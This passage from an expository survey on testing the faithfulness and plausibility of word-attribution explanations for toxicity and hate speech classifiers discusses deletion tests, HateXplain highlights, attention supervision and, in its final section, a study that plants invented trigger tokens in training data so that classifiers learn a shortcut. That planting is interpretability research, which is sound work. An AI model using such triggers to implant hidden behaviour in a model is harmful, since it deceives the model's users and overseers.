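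How much this matters depends on how the program removes a word. Hase and colleagues trained BERT and RoBERTa, a later variant of BERT, on two datasets with ten random seeds each. They removed 20%, 50% or 80% of the tokens at random and treated the drop in accuracy as a sign of how unusual the resulting input was for the model. Accuracy fell least when they replaced tokens with the mask token or blocked the model's attention to them. On film reviews, zero vectors lowered BERT's accuracy by up to 10.45 points more than mask tokens did. Deleting the tokens lowered RoBERTa's accuracy by up to 4.72 points more than blocking attention did. Averaging over likely replacement words produces the most natural sentences, but its accuracy was regularly more than ten points below that of the best method. This suggests that accuracy is an imperfect sign of how unusual an input is, because a replacement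 word can add evidence of its own.

One remedy is to train the classifier on texts with missing words. Each training batch also contains a copy of every text with 50% to 95% of its tokens removed and its label unchanged. This lowered accuracy by 0.7 points on average across six datasets, but raised accuracy on texts with missing words by up to 22.9 points. After this training, the choice of removal method hardly mattered.

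It also changed how attribution methods compared. On SNLI, a dataset about whether one sentence follows from another, LIME had a sufficiency of 20 points (a point is 0.01 of probability) with ordinary BERT models, and integrated gradients had 44. With the models trained on holes, the figures were 27 and 33. LIME still did better, but its lead shrank from 24 points to 6.

After this retraining, however, the explanations describe a different classifier. A platform could retrain its own model this way, but an outsider studying Perspective API could not. Retraining on moderation data also carries a risk that could not have shown up in the six datasets, because none of them concerned toxicity. If the comment about the gay neighbour is labelled "toxic", its training copy may lose "idiot" but keep "gay" and the label. Enough such copies could teach the classifier to treat "gay" as a sign of toxicity,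 which is the shortcut the explanation is supposed to expose.

### Retraining, trained masks and soft deletion

An older remedy, called ROAR (remove and retrain), deletes the top-scored words throughout a dataset and trains a new classifier on what is left. If the new classifier does worse than one trained after random deletions, the scores count as faithful. Madsen, Meade and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating the Faithfulness of Importance Measures in NLP*, introduced a recursive version that masks some words, retrains, computes new scores and repeats. They tested four attribution methods on eight datasets, with RoBERTa and with recurrent networks that use attention. A method's faithfulness depended on both the model and the task, so a method that is faithful for a film-review classifier may not be for a toxicity classifier.

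Retraining means that every classifier has been trained on text with gaps like those in its test input. It also takes a lot of compute, since masking in steps of 10% requires about ten training runs for each combination of method, model and dataset. Retraining can only assess a method over a whole dataset, so it cannot show whether the highlight on one person's comment is faithful, and it tests the retrained classifiers rather than the one that produced the highlight.

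*Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models* (2023) keeps the repeated masking but avoids the repeated training. The developer fine-tunes the classifier once on partly masked texts. The test then computes the attribution scores, masks the 10% of words that score highest, recomputes the scores on the masked text, and continues until every word is masked. At each step, a statistical test checks whether the masked text still resembles the classifier's training data. This method can test the deployed classifier itself, provided that its developer trained it this way from the start. The paper also argues that occlusion is a valid attribution method only on such classifiers, because occlusion masks words too.

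*Incorporating Attribution Importance for Improving Faithfulness Metrics* (Zhao and Aletras, 2023) proposes deleting words only partially. Ordinary comprehensiveness treats all highlighted words alike, even when their scores differ. The soft version randomly masks some of the numbers in each word's embedding, in proportion to the word's score. If "idiot" had a score of 1 and "gay" 0.75, soft comprehensiveness would mask all 768 numbers for "idiot" and about 576 of those for "gay". Soft sufficiency would keep those numbers and mask the rest. *Comparing Explanation Faithfulness between Multilingual and Monolingual Fine-tuned Language Models* (2024) describes the soft measures as more robust than the hard ones. It divides each measure by its value for random scores, so a result above 1 is better than chance.

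Soft deletion usefully takes the size of the scores into account. It probably does not solve the out-of-distribution problem, because an embedding with three quarters of its numbers missing does not represent a real word either. The result also depends on how the scores are scaled. Squaring them would leave the ranking unchanged but reduce the score for "gay" from 0.75 to 0.56, so the program would blank out about 430 numbers in that word's embedding.

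### Words that hide each other

The earlier classifier, for which either "idiot" or "moron" is enough, gives the comment "You idiot, you moron" an output of 1. An explanation that highlights only "idiot" has a sufficiency of 0, the best possible, because that word alone produces the same output. Its comprehensiveness is also 0, the worst possible, because the output stays at 1 when "idiot" is deleted.

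Deleting more than one word helps, because the output falls to 0 once both insults are gone. The average over one and two deletions is then 0.5 for a ranking that puts the insults first. But occlusion would not produce that ranking, since it gives both insults a score of 0, the same as "you". One reason to recompute the scores after every deletion is that occlusion gives the remaining insult its full score of 1 once the other is gone.

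Redundancy causes a separate problem for retraining. If "gay" and "pride" always occur together in the data, a new classifier trained without "gay" can learn to use "pride" instead and lose no accuracy. Plain ROAR would count "gay" as unimportant, even if the original classifier relied on it entirely. In the recursive version, the next round of scores should pick out "pride", and accuracy falls when that word is deleted too.

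The repeated scoring makes the test less useful for assessing a single highlight. The result depends on a series of explanations, each for a shorter text than the last, and a moderator sees only the first.

### Comparing one classifier with another

Researchers often use these measures to argue that one classifier is easier to explain than another. With AOPC, that argument can fail even if both explanations are perfect. For example, a comment might have two relevant words among several others, and the test deletes those two in turn. If either word alone is enough for a full output of 1, the total drop in output is 0 after the first deletion and 1 after the second. The average is 0.5, the highest score any ranking of the words can get on that classifier. If the classifier needs both words, the total drop is 1 after each deletion, and the average is 1.

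*Normalized AOPC* (2024) makes this case with its own toy models. It shows that the highest and lowest possible AOPC depend on how a classifier works inside, and questions the conclusions that many influential studies have drawn from comparing models. It proposes rescaling each score by those limits. In the example, the lower limit is 0, for a ranking that starts with two irrelevant words, and the upper limits are 0.5 and 1, so both perfect rankings get a normalised score of 1. For the neighbour comment, with the linear classifier, the wrong order "gay", "idiot" would get 0.493/0.568 = 0.87.

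Finding the limits means finding the best and worst orders of deletion. Six words have 720 possible orders, and twenty have more than 10¹⁸. The amount of computing required is the main drawback, according to the paper itself.

A cheaper normalisation, which Zhao and Aletras took over from earlier work, compares the highlight with an empty input. Let *S* = 1 − max(0, *p*(*x*) − *p*(*r* alone)), and let *S*₀ be the same quantity with nothing highlighted. Then

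normalised sufficiency = (*S* − *S*₀) / (1 − *S*₀)

Higher scores are better on this measure, unlike the original. In the neighbour comment, "idiot" scores 0.87 and "gay" 0.70. The measure adjusts for how far the probability can fall in total, but this does not help with the two classifiers above, since the total fall is 1 for both. It also makes every result depend on the classifier's output for an empty text, which may be the most unusual input.

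### How to read a sufficiency score

In the table for the neighbour comment, the sufficiency of "idiot" equals the comprehensiveness of "gay". Both are 0.113, which is what "gay" adds when "idiot" is already present, so the sufficiency of "idiot" describes the words outside the highlight. Kamp, Beinborn and Fokkens (2025), in *Learning from Sufficient Rationales*, propose renaming sufficiency "contextual impact" for much the same reason.

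Researchers computed sufficiency for passages that people had marked, using four small language models and six datasets, including HateXplain, a collection of posts labelled as hate speech, offensive or normal. They reasoned that if a low score meant an informative passage, the classifier should be right more often on texts with low scores. Instead, the models were generally right more often on the tenth of texts with the highest scores than on the tenth with the lowest, although there was little difference for one model, ModernBERT. They conclude that sufficiency does not measure how informative a passage is in absolute terms.

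Arithmetic may explain part of this pattern. Kamp and colleagues illustrate the measure with the probability of the correct label. If they used that label throughout, the probability starts high for a correct prediction and can fall a long way, while for a mistaken prediction that starts at 0.2 it can fall by at most 0.2. Either way, the advice not to read the score in absolute terms still holds. The average score was positive for BERT across the tasks and negative overall for ModernBERT, which means ModernBERT tended to be more confident when it saw only the marked words. On HateXplain, all four models had lower, and therefore better, scores for the words marked by any annotator than for the words marked by all of them, as one would expect if longer highlights score better whatever their quality.

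### When the method and the test do the same calculation

Comprehensiveness for a one-word highlight equals that word's occlusion score. No method can therefore beat occlusion on one-word highlights, however the classifier works internally, so occlusion's top score is not evidence that it is faithful in any wider sense. LIME also learns from copies of the text with words missing, and in *ERASER* it had the highest average comprehensiveness on six of the seven datasets.

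Hase and colleagues searched directly for the highlight with the best score. They gave each method the same amount of computation, typically 1,000 passes through the model. Even a random search, which tries random sets of words and keeps the best, had better sufficiency than LIME in nine of ten comparisons. A more careful search, which makes small changes to a highlight and keeps those that help, beat LIME's comprehensiveness by up to 20.8 points. They take this as a reason to use the search as the explanation method, at least on classifiers trained on texts with missing words. That is consistent if good comprehensiveness is the goal, but the measure can then no longer serve as an independent check, because the search directly optimizes it. The same doubt applies to generative models. In *Noiser*, Ghasemi Madani, Gema and colleagues (2025) found that a method that adds noise to embeddings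 far outscored nine others on soft measures that also corrupt embeddings.

Manna and Sett (2024), in *Faithfulness and the Notion of Adversarial Sensitivity in NLP Explanations*, repeat the complaint that deletion tests mostly measure how similar a method is to the test, and suggest one that deletes nothing. They search for a small change to the text that reverses the classifier's decision. The change can be a near-synonym, a misspelling, or a different name, place or number. They argue that the classifier must have reasoned differently about the two versions, so a faithful method should rank the words differently. With *τ* for the correlation between the two rankings, the distance is

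*d* = 1 − (*τ* + 1)/2

which is 0 for identical rankings and 1 for opposite ones. They applied the test to six attribution methods on film reviews, news and hateful tweets, and the results were consistent across the three kinds of change.

Manna and Sett describe a large distance as necessary but not sufficient for faithfulness. It is not sufficient, because a method that assigned new random scores to every text would average about 0.5. The claim that it is necessary is harder to accept. Suppose the linear classifier also added 1 for "fool". Changing "My neighbour is an idiot" to "My neighbour is a fool" would lower the probability of "toxic" from 0.88 to 0.27, which reverses the decision at a threshold of 0.5. In both versions the insult is the only word that raises the toxicity score, so the correct rankings for "toxic" are identical and *d* is 0. If each explanation instead refers to the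 predicted class, the insult drops from first place to last, because it counts against "non-toxic", and the method does better on the test only because the sign convention changed. The test can give reason to suspect a method whose scores never change, but a low distance does not prove that a method is unfaithful.

### Deleting keywords from Portuguese hate speech

Carvalho, Gonçalo Oliveira and Silva (2026), in *Unsupervised Evaluation of Explanations for Hate Speech Classification in Portuguese*, applied a deletion test to moderation. They trained a random forest and XGBoost, two classifiers that each combine many decision trees, on 7,000 Brazilian Instagram comments, half of them offensive, with an average length of 12 to 15 words. They then deleted the words an explanation had picked out and measured how well the classifiers still recovered the correct labels. The table gives the lowest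 F1 scores for each way of choosing words.

| Words deleted | Random forest | XGBoost |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.79 | 0.79 |
| Chosen by SHAP | 0.40 | 0.42 |
| Chosen by LIME | about 0.5 | about 0.5 |
| Marked by annotators | 0.54 | 0.52 |
| Random | 0.60 | 0.61 |
| Random, sparing the words that annotators had marked | 0.65 | 0.64 |

Carvalho and colleagues conclude that SHAP and LIME give faithful explanations, and more faithful ones than people do. Their evidence is weaker for the random forest than for XGBoost. For the random forest, SHAP selected an average of about 12 words per comment, compared with about 4 for random deletion. Since 12 words is most of a typical comment, the low F1 score of 0.40 may have little to do with which words SHAP selected. The researchers also counted any comment with too few words left as not offensive. On a balanced test set, a classifier that labeled every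 comment inoffensive would have an F1 of 0.33 if the score averages the two classes, which is not far below 0.40. For XGBoost, SHAP selected about 4 words, the same number as random deletion, and F1 was still 19 points lower.

The comparison with people is weaker, because annotators marked words only in offensive comments, while SHAP and LIME could choose words in all comments. The study also used two large language models to classify comments and list the words behind each decision. Deleting those words lowered F1 from 0.82 to 0.61 for LLaMa3 and from 0.87 to 0.65 for Gemma3. Carvalho and colleagues infer that the language models' explanations are less faithful than those SHAP and LIME produce for the other classifiers. But LLaMa3 listed only about 2.5 words per comment, and the study had no random-deletion baseline for either language model.

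Using correct labels is a problem especially when the classifier relies on a shortcut. At a threshold of 0.7, the linear classifier wrongly flags "I am a gay teacher". A faithful explanation highlights "gay", and deleting that word corrects the decision. This raises the F1 score, which the test counts against the explanation. Comprehensiveness would give the same highlight full credit because it measures the change in the probability of the classifier's own prediction, which falls by 0.61. Tests that retrain the classifier and measure accuracy have the same weakness, since removing a harmful cue may improve accuracy.

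### Stating the interventions in advance

*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, in which Guide Labs describes its own model, defines faithfulness by two conditions. Agreement requires the scores to predict the effects of the stated interventions to within the tolerance. Validity requires that training has prepared the model for the altered inputs. Guide Labs meets the validity condition by training its model to fill in masked text, so the model has already seen inputs with masked words.

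Validity deals with the out-of-distribution objection by excluding the tests that are open to it. For an ordinary toxicity classifier, deletion therefore cannot establish faithfulness until someone retrains the classifier on texts with words deleted. That seems fair, but it leaves most deployed classifiers without a test.

When words are redundant, agreement between predicted and actual changes in output shows which deletions an attribution gets right, and comprehensiveness does not. For the classifier that needs only one of two insults, deleting either word changes the output by 0, and deleting both changes it by 1. If each word has a score of *s* and the scores add up, the prediction is wrong by *s* for one deletion and by |2*s* − 1| for two. The largest error is smallest at *s* = 1/3, where every deletion has an error of 1/3. So no attribution can be faithful to both kinds of deletion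 at a tolerance below 1/3. With occlusion, both words score 0, which is exactly right for single deletions but wrong by 1 for the pair. Shapley values of 0.5 per word are right for the pair but wrong by 0.5 for single deletions.

The definition also makes classifiers somewhat easier to compare, because a perfect prediction has an error of 0 for any classifier. However, a tolerance of 0.5 is stricter for a classifier whose scores range from −20 to 50 than for one whose scores range from −2 to 5. The test can still resemble the method it evaluates, but this now depends on an explicit choice of interventions. If that list contains only single deletions, occlusion is perfect by construction.

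The choice of intervention should therefore depend on what the explanation is used for, and it need not involve deletion. The teacher whose comment was blocked may want to know what would have happened if it had said "straight" instead of "gay". "I am a straight teacher" is an ordinary sentence, and others like it could well have appeared in the classifier's training data, so this intervention is much closer to valid without masks or retraining. If "straight" itself has no effect, the toxicity score should fall by exactly the attribution of "gay", and anyone who can run the classifier can check whether it does.

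## How is plausibility measured, and does a plausible explanation tend to be faithful?

Measuring plausibility by overlap with people's highlights requires a collection of texts in which people have marked their reasons. Mathew, Saha and colleagues (2020) describe *HateXplain* as the first such collection for hate speech, and researchers now use it widely to test explanations of hate speech classifiers.

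### The posts and their highlights

HateXplain contains 20,148 posts, 9,055 from Twitter and 11,093 from the social network Gab. The researchers found them by searching for words from existing lists of hateful and offensive terms, so openly abusive vocabulary is common. Three crowd workers labelled each post as hate speech, offensive or normal, and the majority decided. In 919 cases the three workers each chose a different label, and the researchers left those posts out of their experiments. If the majority chose "hate speech" or "offensive", two or three workers highlighted the words that could justify that label. They highlighted an average of about 5.5 tokens per post, and the average post was 23 tokens long.

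The workers who highlighted a post were not always those who had labelled it, so a highlight is sometimes one person's reason for another person's judgement. Posts labelled "normal" have no highlights. If a classifier flags a harmless post because it contains "gay", there is no human highlight to compare the explanation with, so plausibility scores miss the kind of error the toy classifier makes on "I am a gay teacher".

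The highlights also include the names of groups. "Moslems" is among the three most common content words in the highlights for hate speech, as "white" is for offensive posts. Workers had some reason to mark these words, since whether a post is hate speech depends partly on whom it attacks. But if a classifier raised its score at every mention of Muslims, its explanations would agree with the workers' highlights on hateful posts, and it would also wrongly flag harmless posts that mention Muslims.

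### Three scores for overlap

Mathew and colleagues took three measures of plausibility from *ERASER*. If *H* is the set of words that people highlighted and *E* the set that the explanation highlights, their intersection over union is

IoU = |*H* ∩ *E*| / |*H* ∪ *E*|

and the two highlights match if this is more than 0.5. Precision is the share of the explanation's highlights that match a human one, and recall is the share of human highlights that the explanation matches. IoU F1 combines them:

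F1 = 2 · precision · recall / (precision + recall)

Token F1 uses the same formula but counts individual tokens, so precision is |*H* ∩ *E*| / |*E*| and recall is |*H* ∩ *E*| / |*H*|. The third measure, AUPRC, uses the attribution scores themselves. It is the area under the curve of precision against recall as the threshold for highlighting a token is lowered. The area is 1 if every token that people marked has a higher score than every other token.

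Suppose an annotator highlights only "idiot" in "My gay neighbour is an idiot". The toy classifier adds 4 for "idiot" and 3 for "gay".

| Explanation | IoU | Match? | Token F1 | AUPRC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "idiot" 4, "gay" 3 | 0.5 | no | 0.67 | 1 |
| "idiot" 4, all others 0 | 1 | yes | 1 | 1 |

The first explanation is perfectly faithful, but it either fails completely or gets a perfect score, depending on the measure. The second hides the shortcut and gets a perfect score on all three measures.

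The length of the highlight also affects the score. Mathew and colleagues always took the five highest-scoring tokens, because annotators had marked about five on average. If a person marked only two tokens, the IoU can be at most 2/5, and if a person marked ten, at most 5/10. When the whole highlight counts as one unit, no explanation can match a human highlight of fewer than three or more than nine tokens.

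### When annotators mark different words

Using overlap scores assumes that there is a human highlight to agree with. In *Disagreeing Rationales*, Muscato, Chen and colleagues (2026) measured how well annotators agreed with each other in HateXplain and HateBRXplain, a set of 7,000 Instagram comments about Brazilian politicians. They used Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 minus the ratio of observed disagreement to the disagreement expected by chance. It is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance-level agreement.

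| Dataset | Annotators | Agreement on labels | Agreement on highlighted words |
|---|---|---|---|
| HateXplain | three crowd workers per post | 0.42 | 0.49 |
| HateBRXplain | two experts | 0.75 | 0.62 |

The Brazilian experts agreed more about whether a comment was offensive than about which words made it so. In HateXplain, agreement was slightly higher on the words than on the label, but the two figures cover different posts because workers highlighted words only in posts that the majority had already labelled hateful or offensive. The study also reports an intersection over union between annotators of 0.67 for HateBRXplain and 0.35 for what must be HateXplain (the paper prints HateBRXplain twice). At 0.35, many human highlights in HateXplain would not count as matching each other.

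Most studies merge the highlights by majority vote, keeping a word if at least half of the annotators marked it. One HateXplain post attacks supporters of "illegal immigration and islamic culture" and calls them "idiot liberal progressives". Two annotators labelled it hate speech and marked political and religious words such as "immigration", "islamic" and "progressives". The third labelled it offensive and was the only one to mark "idiot", "refugees" and "culture". The majority vote keeps six words and drops those three, including the only plain insult. It also loses the link between each annotator's label and their reasons, because the annotator who chose "offensive" was the one who marked the insult. The rule's effect also depends on how many annotators highlighted words. If only two did, one mark is half, so the "majority" highlight contains every word that either of them chose.

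Muscato and colleagues also trained classifiers on averaged highlights, in which a word counts for a third if one of three annotators marked it. Their results were mixed, although they conclude that evaluation measures generally favour such softer versions. With one of their two methods, which trains a classifier's attention on the highlights, the best token F1 on HateXplain was 0.681 for averaged highlights and 0.651 for majority highlights. On HateBRXplain, where annotators agreed more, majority highlights did better, scoring 0.745 compared with 0.655.

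### Training attention to match people

If people's highlights are available during training, a developer can use them to make explanations more plausible. Eilertsen, Bjørgfinsdóttir and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning Attention with Human Rationales for Self-Explaining Hate Speech Detection*, call their version of this idea Supervised Rational Attention (SRA). BERT makes its prediction from a special token at the start of the text. SRA takes one of BERT's 144 attention heads (its sets of attention weights) and looks at how much attention the special token pays to each word. Training then minimises

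classification loss + *α* · mean of (*a*ᵢ − *r*ᵢ)²

where *a*ᵢ is the attention on word *i*, *r*ᵢ is 1 if the majority marked the word and 0 if not, and *α* sets how much the match matters. If people marked two words, the second term is smallest when each gets half of the attention. The term applies only to hateful and offensive posts, so normal posts do not teach this head where to look.

The table gives figures for attention-weight explanations on HateXplain. The SRA figures come from Eilertsen and colleagues, and the others come from Mathew and colleagues, who had already trained attention on averaged highlights.

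| Classifier | IoU F1 | Token F1 | AUPRC | Comprehensiveness | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, labels only | 0.130 | 0.497 | 0.778 | 0.447 | 0.057 |
| BERT, averaged highlights | 0.120 | 0.411 | 0.626 | 0.424 | 0.160 |
| BERT, majority highlights (SRA) | 0.539 | 0.651 | 0.753 | 0.417 | −0.013 |
| Recurrent network, labels only | 0.167 | 0.369 | 0.643 | 0.278 | 0.001 |
| Recurrent network, averaged highlights | 0.222 | 0.506 | 0.841 | 0.281 | 0.039 |

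Muscato and colleagues use the second row as their HateXplain baseline. From that baseline to SRA, IoU F1 more than quadruples and token F1 rises by more than half, while comprehensiveness falls by 0.007, less than SRA's variation between random seeds (0.019). So explanations can become far more plausible without the classifier relying more on the highlighted words, at least as measured by deleting them. Sufficiency improves, and its negative value means that SRA's classifier is slightly more confident when it sees only the highlighted words than when it sees the whole post. Eilertsen and colleagues suggest that the rest of the post no longer interferes with its prediction. Alternatively, almost any classifier might score a fragment made up mostly of slurs as very hateful.

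The comparison cannot isolate the effect of training on human highlights, because the baseline was trained on them too. The two classifiers also have different weights, and their explanations come from different layers, so a difference in comprehensiveness could come from the classifier, the explanation or both.

Even the rise in IoU F1 may be partly an artefact, because the newer studies seem to calculate it differently from the original one. One classifier that Muscato and colleagues trained themselves has a lower token F1 than the baseline (0.373 against 0.411) but a higher IoU F1 (0.301 against 0.120). The formula in their appendix doesn't settle the matter, because it is algebraically the same as token F1, yet the published IoU F1 and token F1 figures differ. On AUPRC, SRA's attention is less plausible than ordinary BERT's.

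The recurrent networks give a cleaner comparison, since they differ only in whether training used the highlights. Training with the highlights raised all three plausibility measures, left comprehensiveness unchanged and made sufficiency slightly worse. For BERT, the same training made all five measures worse. Mathew and colleagues also found that a stronger training signal improved plausibility and sufficiency but lowered comprehensiveness.

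Eilertsen and colleagues also varied *α*. Their chosen head's IoU F1 rose from 0.019 with *α* at 0 to 0.537 with *α* at 10, while the classifier's own F1 hardly changed, from 0.671 to 0.683. Individual predictions could still change considerably. For a post comparing refugees to rabid foxes, the probability of "hate speech" rose from 7% to 39%. The experiment did not measure faithfulness at each value of *α*, so it does not show whether the classifier came to depend on the words the head highlighted.

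There is reason to doubt that training the head to match human highlights made its explanations faithful. All 12 heads in layer 8 could learn to match the highlights about equally well, with an IoU F1 between 0.528 and 0.551. Training one head places no direct constraint on the other 143, so information about "gay" can still reach the prediction through them while the trained head highlights "idiot". Eilertsen and colleagues call their classifier self-explaining and contrast it with post hoc methods, which may not reflect the actual decision process. Jacovi and Goldberg had warned against inferring faithfulness from such a label. They argued that a claim of inherent interpretability needs the same faithfulness tests as any post hoc method, and cited attention as an example where that claim had been challenged.

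### Do plausible explanations score as faithful?

Comparing explanations of the same classifier avoids some of these problems. For the BERT that learned from averaged highlights, LIME was more plausible than attention (token F1 of 0.452 against 0.411) and more faithful on the deletion tests (comprehensiveness of 0.500 against 0.424). For the BERT trained on labels alone, attention was slightly ahead on plausibility and comprehensiveness, and LIME was ahead on sufficiency. LIME has an advantage on deletion tests because it works by deleting words, so these results are weak evidence of a link between plausibility and faithfulness.

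In Portuguese, SRA had a token F1 of 0.745, compared with 0.670 for LIME and 0.683 for SHAP, which were applied to a classifier built from the same language model. SRA's comprehensiveness was 0.454, compared with 0.909 for LIME and 0.846 for SHAP. Some of that gap may come from SRA's shorter highlights, because deleting fewer words usually lowers the probability less. Its precision of 0.935 and recall of 0.668 imply about 0.7 highlighted words for every word that people marked, compared with about 0.9 for LIME. The gap is still large, and SRA had the lowest comprehensiveness of the three methods despite having the highest token F1.

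Whether classifiers with more plausible explanations also have more faithful ones depends on the measures used. Muscato and colleagues correlated AUPRC with soft comprehensiveness, which masks words in proportion to their scores, and found −0.28 on HateXplain and −0.12 on HateBRXplain. With only about ten classifiers per dataset, neither figure is distinguishable from zero. They do not report the correlation between token F1 and ordinary comprehensiveness, but calculated from their table, it is about 0.43 for the ten HateXplain classifiers and about 0.87 for the nine HateBRXplain ones, so in Portuguese the more plausible explanations did look more faithful. *Normalized AOPC* gives reason to distrust such comparisons between classifiers, but a correlation as high as 0.87 should not simply be dismissed.

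We would also expect this result if the classifiers mostly relied on the words that people object to. In "My neighbour is an idiot", the toy classifier and a human annotator both pick "idiot", so an explanation that highlights the insult is both plausible and faithful. HateXplain, with its many slurs, probably contains a lot of posts like this. An explanation can have one property without the other when a classifier relies on something that people would not accept as a reason, and explanations are supposed to reveal those cases. A high average correlation on openly abusive posts therefore does not justify trusting a plausible highlight on a post where the classifier may be using a shortcut.

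Carvalho and colleagues ran a deletion test on human highlights. Deleting the highlighted words hurt the classifiers more than deleting words at random, so people had evidently marked many words that the classifiers used. These people knew nothing about the classifiers, so the result shows that the classifiers had learned some sensible cues, but it cannot show that a person's highlight explains a particular decision.

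### Is plausibility the better yardstick?

Mihaila (2026), in *Learning to Explain*, argues for measuring plausibility, at least for high-stakes uses where people need to understand the explanation. He makes three complaints about tests of faithfulness. Deleting words creates out-of-distribution inputs. A network may have several routes to the same prediction, so its output may stay the same even when a word it was using is deleted. And without a known correct explanation, a test of faithfulness is circular, whereas human highlights at least provide something definite to compare with.

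His method, ExpNet, applies this view. For each token, it takes 24 attention weights from BERT's last layer, which are the attention from the special token to that token and from that token to the special token in each of the 12 heads. A small network with 417 weights converts them into a probability that a person would mark the token. BERT stays unchanged. Mihaila trained ExpNet on film reviews and ungrammatical sentences, using highlights that came mostly from a language model. He then tested it on HateXplain, which is a demanding test because the training data contained no hate speech.

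| Method | Token F1 on HateXplain |
|---|---|
| ExpNet | 0.473 |
| Grad-CAM (gradients at the last hidden layer) | 0.396 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.345 |
| Random | 0.293 |
| LIME | 0.290 |
| SHAP | 0.276 |

ExpNet leads on this measure, but it could highlight any number of words in each post, while the other methods were limited to their top nine or fewer. On a measure based only on word ranking, some gradient-based methods did slightly better than ExpNet on HateXplain. LIME's near-random result also depends on the setup, since LIME came close to attention in the earlier study by Mathew and colleagues.

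ExpNet's stated goal is to learn which tokens are important for BERT's decisions, but the evaluation doesn't test whether it does. Mihaila trained it to agree with human highlights and then scored it on that agreement, which is circular in much the same way as judging LIME by deleting words. In discussing one film review, Mihaila faults LIME and integrated gradients for highlighting "ride" and "for", words that "may be salient to the model" but are not the ones people identify as driving the sentiment. If those words did matter to the model, a faithful explanation would have to highlight them.

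Jacovi and Goldberg had earlier described this kind of system, in which a separate component learns from human explanations to write its own. They write that plausibility is the dominant property of such a system and that nothing guarantees its faithfulness. They add that people can neither judge faithfulness nor supply training data for it. They also object to using correct labels in tests of faithfulness, because a method should explain wrong predictions as well as right ones. ExpNet learned only from posts that BERT had classified correctly, and Mihaila evaluated every method only on such posts, but a moderator handling an appeal is often looking at a post that was misclassified.

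Asking people directly whether an explanation is faithful does not show whether it is. Muscato and colleagues showed five people 40 posts with a classifier's prediction and its highlights, and asked them to rate how well the highlights reflected what had probably influenced the prediction. For one hateful post, the highlight had 11 words, including "true", "if", "do", "my" and "who", and four of the five raters gave it the top score for faithfulness. They may have been right, but they could not check, because they had no way to delete a word and run the classifier again.

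Mihaila's complaints about deletion tests are largely justified, but plausibility is not a substitute for those tests. Suppose a developer repairs the toy classifier by setting the weight of "gay" to 0. The human highlight for "My gay neighbour is an idiot" is "idiot" both before and after the repair, so the same explanation scores well on plausibility for both classifiers, although it is complete only for the repaired one. A deletion test measures the classifier imperfectly, but the human highlight contains no information about the classifier. Mihaila nearly concedes this in the limitations section, which says that ExpNet's output should be read as matching how annotators reason and not as ground truth. To check whether the repair worked, the developer needs to know which words the classifier uses, and annotators cannot provide that information.

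## Do attributions find the cue a classifier actually uses?

Researchers can avoid the weaknesses of human highlights and deletion tests by training a classifier on a cue they created. They then know which words the classifier uses and can check whether an attribution method ranks those words first. Bastings and colleagues designed such a test for text classifiers.

### Planting a cue

They used three datasets with two labels each. SST2 contains sentences from film reviews, with an average length of 20 tokens. IMDB contains whole reviews, which are about ten times as long, and the third dataset contains comments from Wikipedia, 9% of them toxic. The researchers invented tokens that occur in none of these texts, such as #0 and #1. They copied randomly chosen texts, inserted the tokens at random positions, and let the tokens alone determine each copy's label. They used three kinds of cue.

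| Cue | Rule | Tokens in the cue |
|---|---|---|
| Single token | #0 means label 0, and #1 means label 1 | 1 |
| Token in context | The same rule, but only if another special token also occurs in the text | 2 |
| Ordered pair | Both #0 and #1 occur, and the first one gives the label | 2 |

The two-token cues imitate shortcuts that earlier studies found in real classifiers. BERT models trained on IMDB largely ignore the rest of a review if it contains a rating such as "3 out of 10", but "3" alone doesn't indicate a bad review.

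The copies made each dataset 20% larger. For the two-token cues, the researchers also inserted just one of the tokens into some original texts without changing the labels, so that neither token was unusual or informative on its own. They trained BERT and an LSTM, a type of recurrent network, on each of the nine combinations of dataset and cue.

Two checks confirmed that the classifiers used the cues. On test texts that all contained a cue, every classifier trained on the altered data was at least 99.7% accurate. Classifiers trained on the original data were 50% accurate on the same texts, which is no better than guessing, so the rest of the text did not predict the label and high accuracy required using the cue. Training on the altered data lowered average accuracy on ordinary texts by at most 0.6 points.

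A classifier might still use words other than the cue. If the cue indicates a positive label and the review contains "wonderful", both could contribute to the prediction. The researchers therefore repeated the test on texts where the cue contradicted the original label, and the results were very similar.

They scored each attribution method on precision and rank. For a cue of *k* tokens, precision is the share of the method's top *k* tokens that belong to the cue, averaged over all texts. Rank is the position of the cue's lowest-ranked token, so the best possible rank is 1 for a single token and 2 for a pair. If a method puts one token of a pair first and the other 26th, its precision on that text is 0.5 and its rank is 26.

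### Which methods found the planted cues

The table shows precision on the Wikipedia comments for the single token, the token in context and the ordered pair, in that order. The integrated gradients explain the score, not the probability.

| Method | BERT | LSTM |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient, L2 norm | 0.99, 0.99, 1.00 | 0.37, 0.54, 0.56 |
| Gradient, mean | 0.41, 0.45, 0.44 | 0.59, 0.48, 0.60 |
| Gradient times input | 0.41, 0.43, 0.47 | 1.00, 0.68, 0.88 |
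| Integrated gradients, zero baseline | 0.41, 0.43, 0.47 | 1.00, 0.95, 0.95 |
| Integrated gradients, mask (BERT) or unknown-word (LSTM) baseline | 0.69, 0.50, 0.47 | 1.00, 0.71, 0.78 |
| LIME, 3,000 copies | 1.00, 0.59, 0.78 | 1.00, 0.85, 0.66 |

The L2 norm of the gradient did best on BERT, with a precision of at least 0.99 in seven of the nine settings and a low of 0.87 for the token in context in the long IMDB reviews. The precision of gradient times input on BERT ranged from 0.29 to 0.59. On the LSTM, the L2 norm had a precision of about 0.5 in six of the nine settings, while gradient times input found the single token every time. Bastings and colleagues suggest that BERT's gradients are less noisy because of its residual connections, which carry a layer's input past the layer unchanged.

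Precision alone can make a method look worse than it is. On the Wikipedia comments, the L2 norm put the single token first in only 37% of texts for the LSTM, but the token's average rank was 2, so a developer checking the top few words would usually have seen it. The token in context had an average rank of 26, so one of its two tokens was often far down the list.

Small choices within a method mattered as much as the choice of method. For example, the same gradients can be summarised by their mean or their L2 norm. With BERT on Wikipedia comments, the single token had an average rank of 1 with the L2 norm and more than 40 with the mean. Bastings and colleagues use this difference to explain why Pezeshkpour and colleagues, who used the mean in a concurrent study, found a planted token in SST2 only 12% to 13% of the time.

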